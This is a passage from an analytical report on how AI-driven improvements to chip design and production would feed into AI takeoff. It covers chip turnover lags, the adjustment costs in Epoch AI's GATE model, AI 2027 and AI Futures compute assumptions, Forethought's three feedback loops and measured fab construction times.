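At current growth rates, the lag would be only about two months longer if chips never wore out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, doesn't subtract retired chips, because the last two years of sales would make up most of the stock even if every chip ever sold still worked (84% if the stock grows by a factor of 2.5 each year). Volta, Nvidia's generation before Ampere, supplied 96% of the installed computing power of Nvidia's chips in early 2020 and 2% at the end of 2024. Growth in the newer generations accounts for nearly all of that decline, since only about a quarter of Volta's peak computing power had worn out by then in Epoch AI's estimates, which assume an average life of five years.

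### Replacing old chips early

If AI improved chips very quickly, owners might scrap working chips long before they failed. The formula for the lag compares two paths with the same depreciation rate, so although a higher rate shortens the lag, the formula doesn't cover a rate that rises only because the new design has appeared. In that case, if factories produce no more than before, the world has the same number of new chips and fewer old ones. Suppose the stock is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year and the scrapping rate rises from 30% to 60% when the new chip arrives. The stock then settles at 1.6 times its old path instead of twice, and it is smaller throughout than if the scrapping rate had stayed at 30%.

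Early replacement helps when something other than chips is scarce. If a data centre has no spare electricity, its owner can remove old chips to make room for new ones that would otherwise sit unused. But the new chips must still be manufactured. Replacing every chip would take more than three years of normal production in a constant stock with 30% annual depreciation, but only about half of the coming year's output in a stock that grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. Early replacement is therefore most practical when the lag is already short.

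Computing power has been so scarce that an old chip is worth running if its revenue covers its electricity, even beside one that is several times better. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly rental price of a graphics processor had risen by about 30% early that year because demand for computing power exceeded supply. Long-term contracts also slow replacement. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power on such contracts, so chips stay in its fleet for several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

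## A rising price for speed: adjustment costs in Epoch's GATE model

In Epoch AI's GATE model, the decision-maker can install any amount of compute immediately, but each unit costs more the faster the stock of compute grows. Economists call this extra expense an adjustment cost and often use it to explain why firms build up their factories over several years instead of all at once.

### A planner who sees automation coming

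GATE has three groups of equations. The first turns spending on chips and research into effective compute. The second turns effective compute into automation. AI can do more tasks when more compute is used to train it, and running it with more compute supplies more "digital workers" for each task. The third calculates what human and digital workers produce together, and some of that output pays for more chips and research.

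A social planner, an imaginary decision-maker that economists use to find the best path for an economy, controls all the spending. Each year the planner divides world output between consumption, ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, chips, hardware research and software research. The planner also splits the available compute between training AI and running it. The aim is to maximise the long-run benefit that people get from consumption:

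$$\int_0^\infty e^{-(\beta-n)t}\;\frac{c^{\,1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta}\;dt$$

Here *c* is consumption per person, β is the rate at which the planner discounts the future (5% a year), *n* is population growth (0.25% a year) and η sets how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. At the default η of 1.45, doubling someone's consumption divides the benefit they get from the next dollar by 2.7. The planner therefore has some reason to limit spending on chips, since it reduces consumption today to increase it later, when people are richer.

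At the default settings, the planner in *GATE* immediately puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI development, before AI produces much of value. The gains from automation outweigh the adjustment costs, and by default the planner knows exactly how much compute each further step in automation will need.

The link between AI and chip design is weaker in GATE than in Davidson's model. GATE measures research input in money, so AI speeds up hardware research only by enriching the economy that pays for it. Extra spending has a modest effect because the default crowding exponent, λ, is 0.14. Doubling spending on hardware research makes FLOP per dollar grow 10% faster, and a tenfold increase makes it grow 38% faster.

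GATE's research law has no delay term, so new chips always have the latest FLOP per dollar, as they do in the FTM when a user sets the hardware adoption delay to zero.

### The cost equation

The model's documentation from Epoch AI gives total spending on new chips, *S*, as:

$$S = \frac{Q}{\chi\,a\,H}\left[\left(1+\frac{a\,I\,H}{Q}\right)^{\chi}-1\right]$$

*Q* is the compute stock and *H* is FLOP per dollar. *I* is the part of the spending *S* that becomes compute, as in the stock equation, and the rest, *S* − *I*, is the adjustment cost. The adjustment timescale *a* is in years, and 1/*a* is roughly the rate of expansion at which the extra cost becomes serious. The exponent χ sets how steeply the cost then rises.

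The equation is easier to read with a single measure of speed. Let *r* = *IH*/*Q*, the compute added per year as a share of the existing stock. Dividing *S* by *I* gives the cost of each unit of compute as a multiple of its base price, 1/*H*. With the default exponent of 4 and timescale of 2 years, this is:

$$\frac{S}{I} = \frac{(1+2r)^4-1}{8r}$$

The multiple is close to 1 when *r* is very small. It rises to about 2.3 at an *r* of 0.3, 10 at an *r* of 1 and 39 at an *r* of 2. (These figures, and the others below that apply the equation, are worked out from it and do not come from Epoch AI.)

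At an *r* of 0.3, purchases only replace the 30% of chips that drop out of use each year. An *r* of 1 doubles the stock every year, and an *r* of 2 makes it grow about 5.5 times. Because replacements count towards *r*, the chips needed just to keep the stock constant cost 2.3 times the base price. This seems too high, since the factories that made the old chips would presumably still exist.

The multiples are averages over all the compute bought. The last unit costs more, at (1 + 2*r*)<sup>3</sup> times the base price, or 27 times when *r* is 1. The planner keeps buying until this marginal cost equals the value of the extra compute over its life. If compute then became ten times as valuable, *r* would rise only from 1 to 2.7. A sudden jump in the value of AI therefore leads to a much smaller jump in chip purchases.

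### The exponent and the timescale

GATE uses an exponent of 2 and a timescale of one year for ordinary capital. Economists have estimated adjustment costs for this capital from past investment, but Epoch AI cites no such estimate for AI chips. It assumes a higher exponent for chips, 4 (range 3 to 5), because chip production depends on advanced technology and materials whose supply cannot grow quickly. It bases the chip timescale of 2 years (range 1 to 4) on data about how long fabs take to build.

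The table shows the cost of each unit, as a multiple of the base price, for the mildest and steepest settings within these ranges.

| Compute added per year, as a share of the stock | Growth of the stock after depreciation | Exponent 3, timescale 1 year | Exponent 4, timescale 2 years (default) | Exponent 5, timescale 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | none | 1.3 | 2.3 | 8.4 |
| 0.5 | 22% a year | 1.6 | 3.8 | 24 |
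| 1 | doubling every year | 2.3 | 10 | 156 |
| 2 | 5.5 times a year | 4.3 | 39 | 1,476 |

Costs vary enormously, but the speed a given budget can buy varies much less. A budget that gives an *r* of 1 at the default settings would give 2.1 at the mildest settings and about 0.5 at the steepest. Even so, the stock would grow sixfold in a year at the mildest settings and by less than a fifth at the steepest.

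Epoch AI illustrates the timescale with an example that doesn't match the equation. For a timescale of one year and an exponent of 2, the documentation estimates that someone who invests 100% of the current stock per year loses around 70% to adjustment costs. If this means spending as much as the whole stock would cost at the base price, the equation gives an *r* of √3 − 1, so about 73% of the money buys compute and 27% goes to adjustment costs. If it means adding as much compute as already exists, a third of the spending goes to adjustment costs.

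Neither reading gives a loss near 70%, and the example probably swaps the lost and surviving shares. The same example appears in the description of ordinary capital, where the equation again gives a loss of 27%. At the default settings for compute, the loss at this level of spending would be 63%, so the example's figure happens to be roughly right for the defaults.

### How the equation treats a better chip

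GATE measures expansion in computing operations (FLOP), not in chips or factories, which has an odd consequence for AI that designs chips. A fab that switches to a design with twice the FLOP per dollar can make as many chips as before and deliver twice the compute, with no new building or machines. In GATE, the switch doubles *r*, just as building a second fab would. If *r* was 1 before the switch, the total cost of making the same number of chips rises by a factor of 3.9.

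With a fixed budget, the planner has to buy fewer of the better chips. The term (1 + 2*r*)<sup>4</sup> rises from 81 to 161, which takes *r* from 1 to 1.28. Doubling FLOP per dollar therefore raises the compute added each year by only 28%. Without an adjustment cost, the increase would be 100%.

The rest of the gain arrives later. As the stock grows, the same yearly addition becomes a smaller share of it, so the adjustment cost falls. Total compute eventually reaches twice its old path, as it would without the cost. The adjustment cost therefore delays the gains from better designs, and this lag can be measured in the same way as the one from old chips. If the stock was growing 2.5-fold a year, about the recent pace, and spending continues as planned, half the gain from a sudden doubling of FLOP per dollar takes about 23 months to arrive, compared with seven months without the adjustment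 cost. If the stock was constant, the adjustment cost raises the wait from 2.3 years to 4.8.

A one-year hardware adoption delay, Davidson's best guess, has a similar effect. Added to the gradual turnover of chips, it would make the wait 19 months in the fast-growing stock and 3.3 years in the constant one. GATE therefore slows the arrival of better designs slightly more than this delay would, although its equations contain no delay. But twelve months after the new design appears, the fast-growing stock in GATE is already 29% above its old path, whereas a one-year delay would have left it unchanged.

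Better software avoids the adjustment cost entirely because it raises effective compute without changing *Q*. This is software's second advantage over hardware in GATE, in addition to its immediate effect on old chips. If the model measured expansion by the number of chips instead, software would lose this second advantage over chip designs that existing production lines can make, but the cost would still apply to new factories.

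### What money and foresight can do

With a fixed delay, extra spending cannot bring a new chip to market any sooner. In GATE, the planner can always trade money for time. To add as much compute as already exists, the planner would pay about 3.8 times the base price over two years, 10 times over one year and 39 times over six months. Doing it in one month would cost about 4,000 times the base price. (This ignores the growth of the stock during the purchase, which would lower the cost somewhat.)

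The equation sets no minimum wait, but the size of the world economy imposes one in practice. The AI chips sold by the end of 2024 would have cost about $200 billion at the H100's price of $30,000. Buying as many again in a month would have cost more than $800 trillion, over seven times the world's annual output. Buying them in six months would have cost about $8 trillion, which the world could have afforded. Epoch AI also solves the model in one-year steps, so a purchase probably has no effect until the next step. That wait comes from the method of calculation and would shrink with shorter steps.

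In Davidson's model, hardware spending starts to grow faster only at wake-up. GATE's planner can start earlier because it knows what AI will be worth. Spreading purchases over more years lets the compute stock grow more gradually, which lowers adjustment costs. Buying early also makes later purchases cheaper, because the same purchase is a smaller fraction of a larger stock.

A real investor could prepare more usefully than this. Someone who expected a surge in demand in 2030 could order a fab now and choose which chips to make once it opened. GATE has no separate stock of fabs, so the planner can prepare only by buying chips, which wear out and don't benefit from later improvements in design. The adjustment cost also doesn't depend on how long an expansion has been under way. An industry that has doubled its stock every year for five years pays the same adjustment cost as one that has just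 started doubling.

### The equation and the boom in AI chips

A rough check against recent growth suggests that the default costs are too high. By the end of 2024, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the computing power of roughly 6.7 million H100s, and the total tripled in 2025, which implies an *r* of about 1.1. At that rate, the equation gives a cost of 12 times the base price, or $2.6 trillion a year at the start of 2025 and more as the stock grew. At the H100's ordinary price, all the computing power added in 2025 would have cost about $400 billion. Actual spending was much closer to $400 billion, since Epoch AI expected annual spending on AI chips and data centres together to approach $1 trillion only in 2026.

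The discrepancy doesn't show at GATE's starting values. Epoch AI puts the compute available for running AI at the start of 2025 at 10<sup>28</sup> operations a year. This is a tenth of an outside estimate of total computing power, because much of that hardware would not have been available for AI. At the base price, this stock would cost $10 billion. The default starting investment of $200 billion a year gives an *r* of 1.28, and the stock grows by a factor of 2.7 a year, close to the measured pace. If the stock were worth $200 billion, the same investment would make it grow by only 7% a year.

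Part of the explanation may be that GATE counts scarcity twice. Its base price is what buyers paid for H100s during a shortage, which probably already included a premium for fast delivery. The equation then adds a second premium. But AI chip production has grown so quickly partly by taking factory capacity from other products, as Davidson observed. Once AI chips use most of the capacity at leading fabs, further growth will require building more fabs, and GATE's default costs may become more realistic.

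### The case for a cost instead of a delay

A rising cost, unlike a fixed delay, allows for the fact that chipmakers can pay to shorten some waits. They can outbid other customers for machines and materials, run their lines for longer hours, or build several fabs at once before they know they will need them all. The cheapest options run out first, so each further increase in speed costs more. It also makes sense for the cost to depend on the size of the stock, because a larger industry has more suppliers and trained staff and can add more capacity in a year.

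Smooth costs also suit the way Epoch AI solves the model. Its software starts with a trial plan for 160 years of spending and improves it through many small changes, a method called gradient descent. Including fabs under construction would require tracking when each one was due to open, which would make the planner's problem harder to solve.

The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, called its assumptions about adjustment costs controversial. He also asked for a better explanation of the formulas, especially the one for ordinary capital. But he thought economists had to start somewhere, and that a definite formula gives them something to argue about. He had more praise for the rule that hardware gains improve only new chips, which he considered critical and, to his knowledge, novel. Davidson's model, which came from outside academic economics, had already made this distinction.

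### Objections

In *Comments from Ryan*, a second reviewer, Ryan Greenblatt, thought that GATE represented the path from AI revenue to new fabs better than earlier takeoff models did. His main objection about hardware was that he couldn't tell whether AI could substantially change how fast people build fabs. AI might automate the work or, if it became far more capable than people, bypass the existing supply chain with something like nanotechnology. He called GATE's assumptions on this and related questions "fatal" because they in effect ignore superhuman performance.

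The equation supports his criticism as it applies to fabs. The exponent and the timescale stay constant however capable AI becomes, so in the model AI can provide more money for chips but cannot help the industry expand more efficiently. This omission could matter more than the treatment of chip design. If *r* starts at 1 and the budget is fixed, halving the timescale to one year would raise yearly additions by 53%, compared with 28% from doubling FLOP per dollar. Epoch AI could address the objection by letting the timescale fall as AI automates more tasks, though it would have to guess how quickly.

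Potlogea and Ho (2025), two of GATE's developers, replied to critics in *AI and explosive growth redux*. They acknowledged that some AI researchers find the model far too conservative, while sceptics think it leaves out important bottlenecks. They took criticism from both sides as a reason to avoid confidence in either extreme. Their reply doesn't discuss the speed of fab construction or the form of the adjustment cost.

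The developers concede that the cost equation may not fully capture the limits on advanced chip manufacturing, and they suggest modelling these limits and the supply of electricity explicitly in future work. This is a serious gap if some limits don't respond to price. If ASML can make only a certain number of its most advanced machines in a year, higher bids change who gets them but don't increase the total until ASML expands.

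GATE subtracts all of *S* from world output, so it treats the adjustment cost as using up resources that people could otherwise have consumed. In a real shortage, much of the extra money buyers bid goes to chipmakers and their suppliers as profit, which they can spend or invest. GATE therefore probably overstates the cost of a rapid expansion to the world as a whole, even where it is right about what buyers would pay.

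In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an Empiricrafting podcast episode about the model, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin criticised the planner. Benzell argued that its preferences mainly determine how much the world saves and invests, and do so unrealistically. Governments can change that amount by running deficits, and automation would shift income from workers to owners of capital, who may have different saving habits. He wanted users to be able to set the saving rate themselves. Golub was more favourable to the planner in his review for Epoch AI, pointing out that, apart from the wider benefits of research, sufficiently complete markets would produce the same investments.

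Actual investment is far below what the model's planner chooses. Potlogea and Ho put the model's optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion and admitted that they could not fully explain the difference. When they made the planner unsure how much AI could automate and reduced the returns to research, initial investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above the real figure.

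Because the adjustment cost rises steeply, this error has less effect on hardware. If chip spending fell in the same proportion, the compute added in the first year would drop by only about 12%. The gap in spending between the planner and today's investors is too large for the cost to offset as much. With GATE's starting stock, raising chip spending 55-fold, from $200 billion to a tenth of world output, makes the initial rate of additions 3.4 times higher. GATE's planner would therefore build up compute much faster than real investors have, even after paying about 250 times the base price.

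## Models that take chip supply as given or split the feedback into separate loops

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts takeoff with almost no feedback from AI to hardware. Its models calculate how AI speeds up software research, while computing power either stays fixed or follows a path the forecasters set in advance. Forethought, a research group that includes Davidson, keeps feedback through hardware but separates it from feedback through software, because hardware gains would start later and take longer to arrive.

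### Chip supply in AI 2027

The April 2025 scenario depicts AI taking over all coding and then becoming superintelligent during 2027. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated how much computing power this AI would have. He projected that the world's stock of AI chips would grow 2.25-fold a year, to the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. The projection has held up well so far. Dean expected the equivalent of 18 million H100s by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated about 20 million.

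Dean's growth rate is the product of a 1.35-fold yearly improvement in chip efficiency and a 1.65-fold yearly increase in production. He measures efficiency per area of silicon rather than per dollar, and his figure matches the past trend. Packaging and fast memory are the scarcest inputs to production. Dean expected capacity for each to double every year, but he lowered his production estimate because newer chips are harder to make. Silicon was plentiful by comparison. In 2023, AI chips used at most 3% of the output of TSMC's two most advanced processes, and Dean calculated that they would need no more than about 40% by 2027 even if production doubled every year.

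After 2027, he expected silicon to run short and production growth to fall to about 25% a year, close to Davidson's 22% for all chips.

The leading AI company's computing power grows 3.4-fold a year, faster than the world's, because its share of all chips also rises 1.5-fold a year. This can't last long, since at that rate a company with 20% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2027 would have all of them four years later. Epoch AI expects the top developers' growth to depend more directly on total chip production once they hold a much larger share.

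Dean allows for some AI-designed hardware. He expects leading AI companies to automate the design of specialised chips by 2027, which raises the average new chip to 2.4 times the H100's efficiency instead of 2.2. On his production figures, this adds the equivalent of about 5 million H100s to the stock of 100 million. He keeps the effect small because efficiency gains are getting harder to achieve and the companies would use most of their automated researchers elsewhere. Even this may be optimistic. In the scenario, AI that can do all coding arrives in March 2027, only nine months before the forecast ends, so the chips would need to come from designs that earlier, weaker AI had helped with.

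### A takeoff with fixed hardware

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) leaves hardware growth out of the scenario's takeoff calculation. It starts with a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task in AI research as well as the best human, but faster and more cheaply. It estimates how long human researchers would need to get from there to each later milestone without any more training compute, then divides that time by the speed-up that AIs doing the research would provide, which rises along the way.

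| Stage | Research time with humans only (median) | Speed-up from AI, start to end | Median date of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to AI as good as the best AI researchers | 4 years | 5 to 25 | July 2027 |
| To AI vastly better than the best AI researchers | 19 years | 25 to 250 | November 2027 |
| To AI vastly better than people at every cognitive task | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | April 2028 |

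The four-year figure leaves out a 15% chance that the superhuman coder is already as good as the best researchers. The three medians add up to 118 years of human research, which AI completes in about one year.

Kokotajlo and Lifland focus on software because developers can use a better algorithm almost immediately, while a better chip design takes "substantial time to produce at scale". In terms of Davidson's model, they assume that the hardware adoption delay is longer than the takeoff. Every chip sold during the takeoff then comes from a design made before the takeoff began, so a forecaster can take chip quality as given without losing accuracy.

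Fixed training compute is a stronger assumption, because it also leaves out chips that companies would have bought anyway. On Dean's figures, the leading company's computing power would more than triple during the takeoff year. This omission probably makes the one-year median too long, though perhaps not by much, because companies need time to install the chips and train on them.

The assumption that training compute stays constant fails badly in the slow runs. The 80% interval for the last milestone extends from June 2027 to beyond 2100, so some simulations hold compute constant for more than seventy years. The assumption requires the hardware lag to be longer than the takeoff, but the takeoff's length is what the forecast is supposed to estimate.

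### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced fixed hardware with a growing supply. The leading developer's computing power increases along a set path, more slowly than in *AI 2027*. Slower growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers postpones full coding automation by about a year. Takeoff in this model runs from an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a developer's whole coding staff, to superintelligence. Davidson's takeoff covers a different range of capabilities, so the two models' durations are not directly comparable.

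Growing compute makes extreme outcomes less common. When software research runs into diminishing returns, new chips keep progress going, so fewer simulations stall for decades. But the chips arrive at the same rate whether AI helps chip designers modestly or outperforms all of them.

Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, uses his own judgement to correct for this omission. The model gives a 26% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year and a 43% chance that it lasts less than three. He raises these to 30% and 60%, partly because AI would also automate hardware research and production and the wider economy. He writes that hardware has longer lead times than software, but that "a year might be enough" for it to make a substantial difference. He also thinks AI developers could shift to research that needs less compute.

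His adjustment shortens about three in ten of the takeoffs that last more than three years to less than three years, but it barely changes the chance of a very fast takeoff. One would expect this pattern from a hardware lag of a year or more. The correction is large, and because he makes it outside the model, nobody can check it by changing a parameter.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) still left out hardware automation. Halstead thought that including it would make takeoffs of five years or more "quite unlikely". He capped each simulated takeoff at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with equal probability. A takeoff that would otherwise last eight years therefore has a 50% chance of being cut to five years or less. The cap is easy to understand, but it does not depend on how long it takes to build a fab or how much AI could speed up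 the work.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses only 8 parameters in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. With computing power growing at current rates, AI automates more than 99% of AI research by late 2032 in the median simulation, and most simulations reach 300 to 3,000 times the research output by 2035. So a modeller can predict very large changes within a decade without assuming that hardware growth accelerates.

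### A lag for software too

The August update introduced a delay that earlier takeoff models had left out. Developers must train a model with a new algorithm before they benefit from it. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* explains the problem with the usual formula, which multiplies all the training compute used so far by the latest software efficiency. A new algorithm then improves training runs that ended years ago. The corrected equation applies software efficiency only to new training:

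$$\dot{C} = T\,A$$

*C* is the effective compute that has gone into the best AI system, *T* is the number of training operations per year, and *A* is software efficiency. The equation has the same form as the one for installed chips, in which a better design improves only newly purchased chips.

By the same calculation, if effective training compute was growing tenfold a year, half the gain from a sudden doubling of software efficiency would take 3.6 months to arrive because of the software lag. Half the gain from a better chip takes about seven months to reach the world's compute stock at recent growth rates, even without an adoption delay. The chip's contribution to training then passes through the software lag as well, so software gains still arrive sooner. Lifland and his co-authors found that simulating the training run made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

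*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* then uses the modified AI Futures Model to find out how much computing power matters. If a developer's compute falls to a tenth at the start of a takeoff and stays there, the takeoff takes about six times as long as it would with compute frozen at its original level. The 80% interval is 3.5 to 8 times. If φ is the exponent in the research law for software, the slowdown from dividing compute by *k* is approximately:

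$$N = k^{(\varepsilon+\varphi)/(1+\varphi)}$$

Here ε is the elasticity of research to compute, the percentage by which research slows when compute falls by 1%. If software gains are very hard to find, φ is large and the slowdown in takeoff approaches *k*. If they never get harder to find, φ is zero and takeoff slows only as much as research does. With Davidson's estimate of software returns, φ is 0.8, and a sixfold slowdown implies an ε of about 0.6.

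By the same formula, doubling compute would make takeoff about 1.7 times faster, as long as the elasticity stays the same. A model this sensitive to compute needs a good account of where compute comes from, but the AI Futures Model assumes that AI has no effect on the supply.

### When takeoff is only months away

Recent forecasts make the omission easier to defend. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used a METR report to estimate in November that AI was already making AI progress 1.7 times faster than its historical rate. In the simulations from their existing model that matched this figure, the median arrival date for an AI researcher better than any human was February 2027. All the forecasters now think this milestone will probably come in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at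 virtually all tasks before 2028.

The update came only about fourteen months before the end of 2027. A chip takes about 18 months to get from first design code to working samples, so a chip that AI began designing in November 2026 could not supply any computing power by then. AI might still get more chips out of existing production lines. But if takeoff is this fast, AI will run almost entirely on hardware that people designed, ordered or installed beforehand.

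The omission matters again if progress is slower. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's predicted pace, a figure later revised to 75%. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, long enough for chips improved by early automated researchers to go on sale before it ended.

Growth in chip supply may also slow for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of another scenario project, projects that growth in global AI compute will slow from about 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because the machines that print the smallest circuits are scarce. It describes this as consistent with forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project. If so, a takeoff in the early 2030s would get much less help from new chips than one in 2027, unless AI sped up chip production.

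### Three loops that start at different times

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, which Forethought published in 2025, Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill divide the feedback into three loops according to what AI improves. In the software loop, AI develops better algorithms, training data and ways of using a trained model. The chip technology loop covers the research and design done at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips and more chip factories.

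They expect the software loop to start first, followed by chip technology and then chip production. An AI company can automate its own software research with systems it already runs. Automating chip technology requires AI to do the specialised work of many companies, and some of that work depends on physical tests. Automating chip production also requires robots or other machines that can replace manual workers.

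The lags get longer from software to chip technology to chip production. A software improvement needs a training run, which takes weeks or months. On Davidson's earlier figures, a chip improvement takes about a year, or 2.5 years if it needs a new fab, and adding production capacity takes 2 to 5 years. The chip technology loop therefore combines two very different lags, as does the single delay in his Full Takeoff Model. A fourth loop for manufacturing processes would separate them.

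A slow loop can still have a large effect eventually. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the three feedback loops together could raise effective compute by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before reaching physical limits. For software alone, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes 6 to 16 orders of magnitude from the point at which AI can fully automate AI research. GATE's heat limit leaves room for physical computing power on Earth to grow by 8 or 9 orders of magnitude. Hardware could therefore contribute about as much as software, though mostly later.

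If the software loop fails to accelerate by itself, takeoff could still begin slowly and speed up as first chip technology and then chip production strengthen the feedback. Davidson and his co-authors think even these later explosions could become very fast. An AI Futures forecast with fixed chip supply cannot produce this outcome, because its chip supply grows only at the preset rate when software stalls.

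How fast the production loop could run depends on the rest of industry. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, discuss an "industrial explosion" separately from the growth in AI capabilities. Another Forethought work, *The Industrial Explosion*, estimates its speed. AI that directs human workers could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robot factories using today's physical technology could then build copies of themselves about once a year, and much later nanotechnology might copy itself in days or weeks.

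Doubling every year would be roughly three times as fast as the growth in chip production that Davidson assumed after wake-up, but output would still take 3.3 years to grow tenfold. The average time for a robot factory is also probably too short for chip fabs, which depend on very few suppliers.

### Conditions without dates

Economists who study automated research mostly ask whether growth would accelerate. They start from the research law that GATE and the Full Takeoff Model use. If doubling software efficiency doubles the research input from the same chips, progress accelerates when the returns to R&D, *r*, are greater than one. Each doubling of the research speed then takes 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup> times as long as the one before.

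This condition compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Both are numbers without units, so the condition doesn't represent manufacturing time. An economist who wants to include a production lag, which is measured in years, has to add it separately.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds feedback through the wider economy to the single loop, but it leaves the division of research into software, hardware and data to future work. A model with only one kind of research can't give chips a longer delay than algorithms. In an April 2026 working paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Anton Korinek examine when automating AI research produces explosive growth through feedback loops in "innovation networks", where progress in one field can help research in another. This gives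 hardware a place in the feedback, but a condition for explosive growth doesn't by itself determine how many years growth would take to become explosive.

### Returns to software research

Estimates of *r* for software fall on both sides of one. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses values from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, which gives about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first. It also assumes that full automation initially speeds up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32. It estimates about a 60% chance that AI makes at least three years' worth of progress at the recent overall pace within a year, and about a 20% chance that it makes at least ten years' worth. Forethought acknowledges that these numbers involve a fair amount of guesswork.

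The AI Futures Project uses a different quantity, research taste, meaning skill in choosing experiments and learning from them. It asks whether each doubling of research speed would take less time than the last if taste improved but compute and coding ability did not. The formula for doubling times makes the estimates roughly comparable.

| Estimate | Returns (*r*) | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before |
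|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* takeoff forecast | about 2 | 0.7 |
| Davidson, Full Takeoff Model | 1.25 | 0.87 |
| Forethought, median | 1.2 | 0.89 |
| AI Futures Model, median, taste alone | about 0.8 | 1.2 |

In 38% of the AI Futures Model's simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last. In the median case, doublings slow down, so continued takeoff depends on growing compute and better coding.

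The returns to software research, *r*, are uncertain partly because estimates of software progress differ. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that algorithms become about 3.5 times more efficient each year, while *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* puts software progress at perhaps tenfold a year. If research input grew by the same amount in both cases, the faster estimate would imply returns 1.8 times as high, which could by itself move *r* from below one to well above it.

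### Would scarce compute stop the software loop?

Even high returns to software research may not be enough for a fast takeoff, because researchers need chips to run experiments. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes the sceptical view that takeoff is a long cycle, in which slightly better AI automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and the extra chips allow slightly better AI. On this view, the cycle lasts decades, and its speed depends largely on how quickly chip factories are built.

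The case for a bottleneck is strong if researchers must test new algorithms at close to full scale. A million AI researchers can write code for a million experiments, but they can't run them all on the same chips. Results from small models may also mislead them about large ones. Even Kokotajlo and Lifland, who predict a fast takeoff, suppose that a superhuman coder would speed up coding about a hundredfold but overall progress only fivefold, since researchers would still have to wait for experiments and interpret the results.

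A simple calculation suggests that even a small dependence on chips can stop the acceleration. Suppose research effort is proportional to experiment compute raised to the power ε and AI labour raised to the power 1 − ε. If the chips fix the number of experiments, only the labour part grows as software improves. At Davidson's *r* of 1.25, progress then accelerates only if ε is below 0.2. The sixfold slowdown in the modified AI Futures Model implied an ε of about 0.6, three times that threshold.

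*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes an extreme form of the bottleneck, in which algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute alone. In its model, if growth in compute halves, so does growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. The paper adopts this assumption partly because it simplifies the mathematics. In two families of language models, it found a steady relationship between training compute and task length. This result supports another part of the theory, but leaves open whether more or better researchers could make up for scarce chips.

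The opposing argument is that software progress reduces the compute each experiment needs. If an algorithm needs a tenth of the compute to reach a given level of performance, a developer can run ten times as many experiments at that level on the same chips. In the simple calculation, the experiment part then grows along with the labour part, and an *r* of 1.25 is again enough for acceleration. The argument depends on whether researchers can learn what they need at a fixed level of performance or must keep testing at the frontier, where each experiment uses as much compute as before.

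In the AI Futures Model, better research judgement, or "research taste", multiplies the value of all experiments, so it can also raise progress without more chips. More coding labour raises progress too, but only up to a limit set by experiment compute. The developers are very unsure where this limit lies, and their 90% interval for the speed-up from unlimited coding labour runs from 2-fold to about 200-fold.

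Optimists can also point out that, according to Astral Codex Ten, about half of the growth in effective AI scale since 2020 came from better algorithms. But researchers made those improvements while their chip supply was growing quickly, so the record doesn't show what they would have achieved with a fixed supply. The 1.7-fold acceleration that Lifland and his colleagues inferred in November 2026 is more direct evidence that AI labour can speed up progress. But it comes from the same period of rapid chip growth and is below even the lower end of the range for unlimited coding labour, so it doesn't yet show whether the bottleneck is tight or loose.

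## Whether the assumed lags match measured lead times

Measured lead times are mostly longer than the one year that Davidson's model allows between a chip's design and its release. A new chip for an existing production line takes about a year to arrive in volume from the finished layout, or about two years from the first design code. A new manufacturing process that needs a new fab takes three to five years, or longer if it also needs new machines. GATE's two-year timescale matches the time it takes to build a fab but doesn't cover the further year or two before the fab reaches full output.

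### Building a fab

The largest set of measurements, from VerWey's *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021), covers 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. They took an average of 682 days (about 1.9 years) from the start of construction to the start of production. Regional averages ranged from 584 days in Japan to 781 in Southeast Asia (1.6 to 2.1 years). The US average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while China's fell from 747 in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s. Epoch AI used these data to set GATE's timescale.

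The interval starts when construction does, so it leaves out permits and preparation, which VerWey thinks would push the average above two years. It ends when production begins, although a new fab makes few chips at first and many of them are faulty. The sample excludes expansions of existing fabs, which Samsung and TSMC often choose instead of building new ones. It does include memory makers' factories, so a new plant for the memory in AI chips probably takes about as long.

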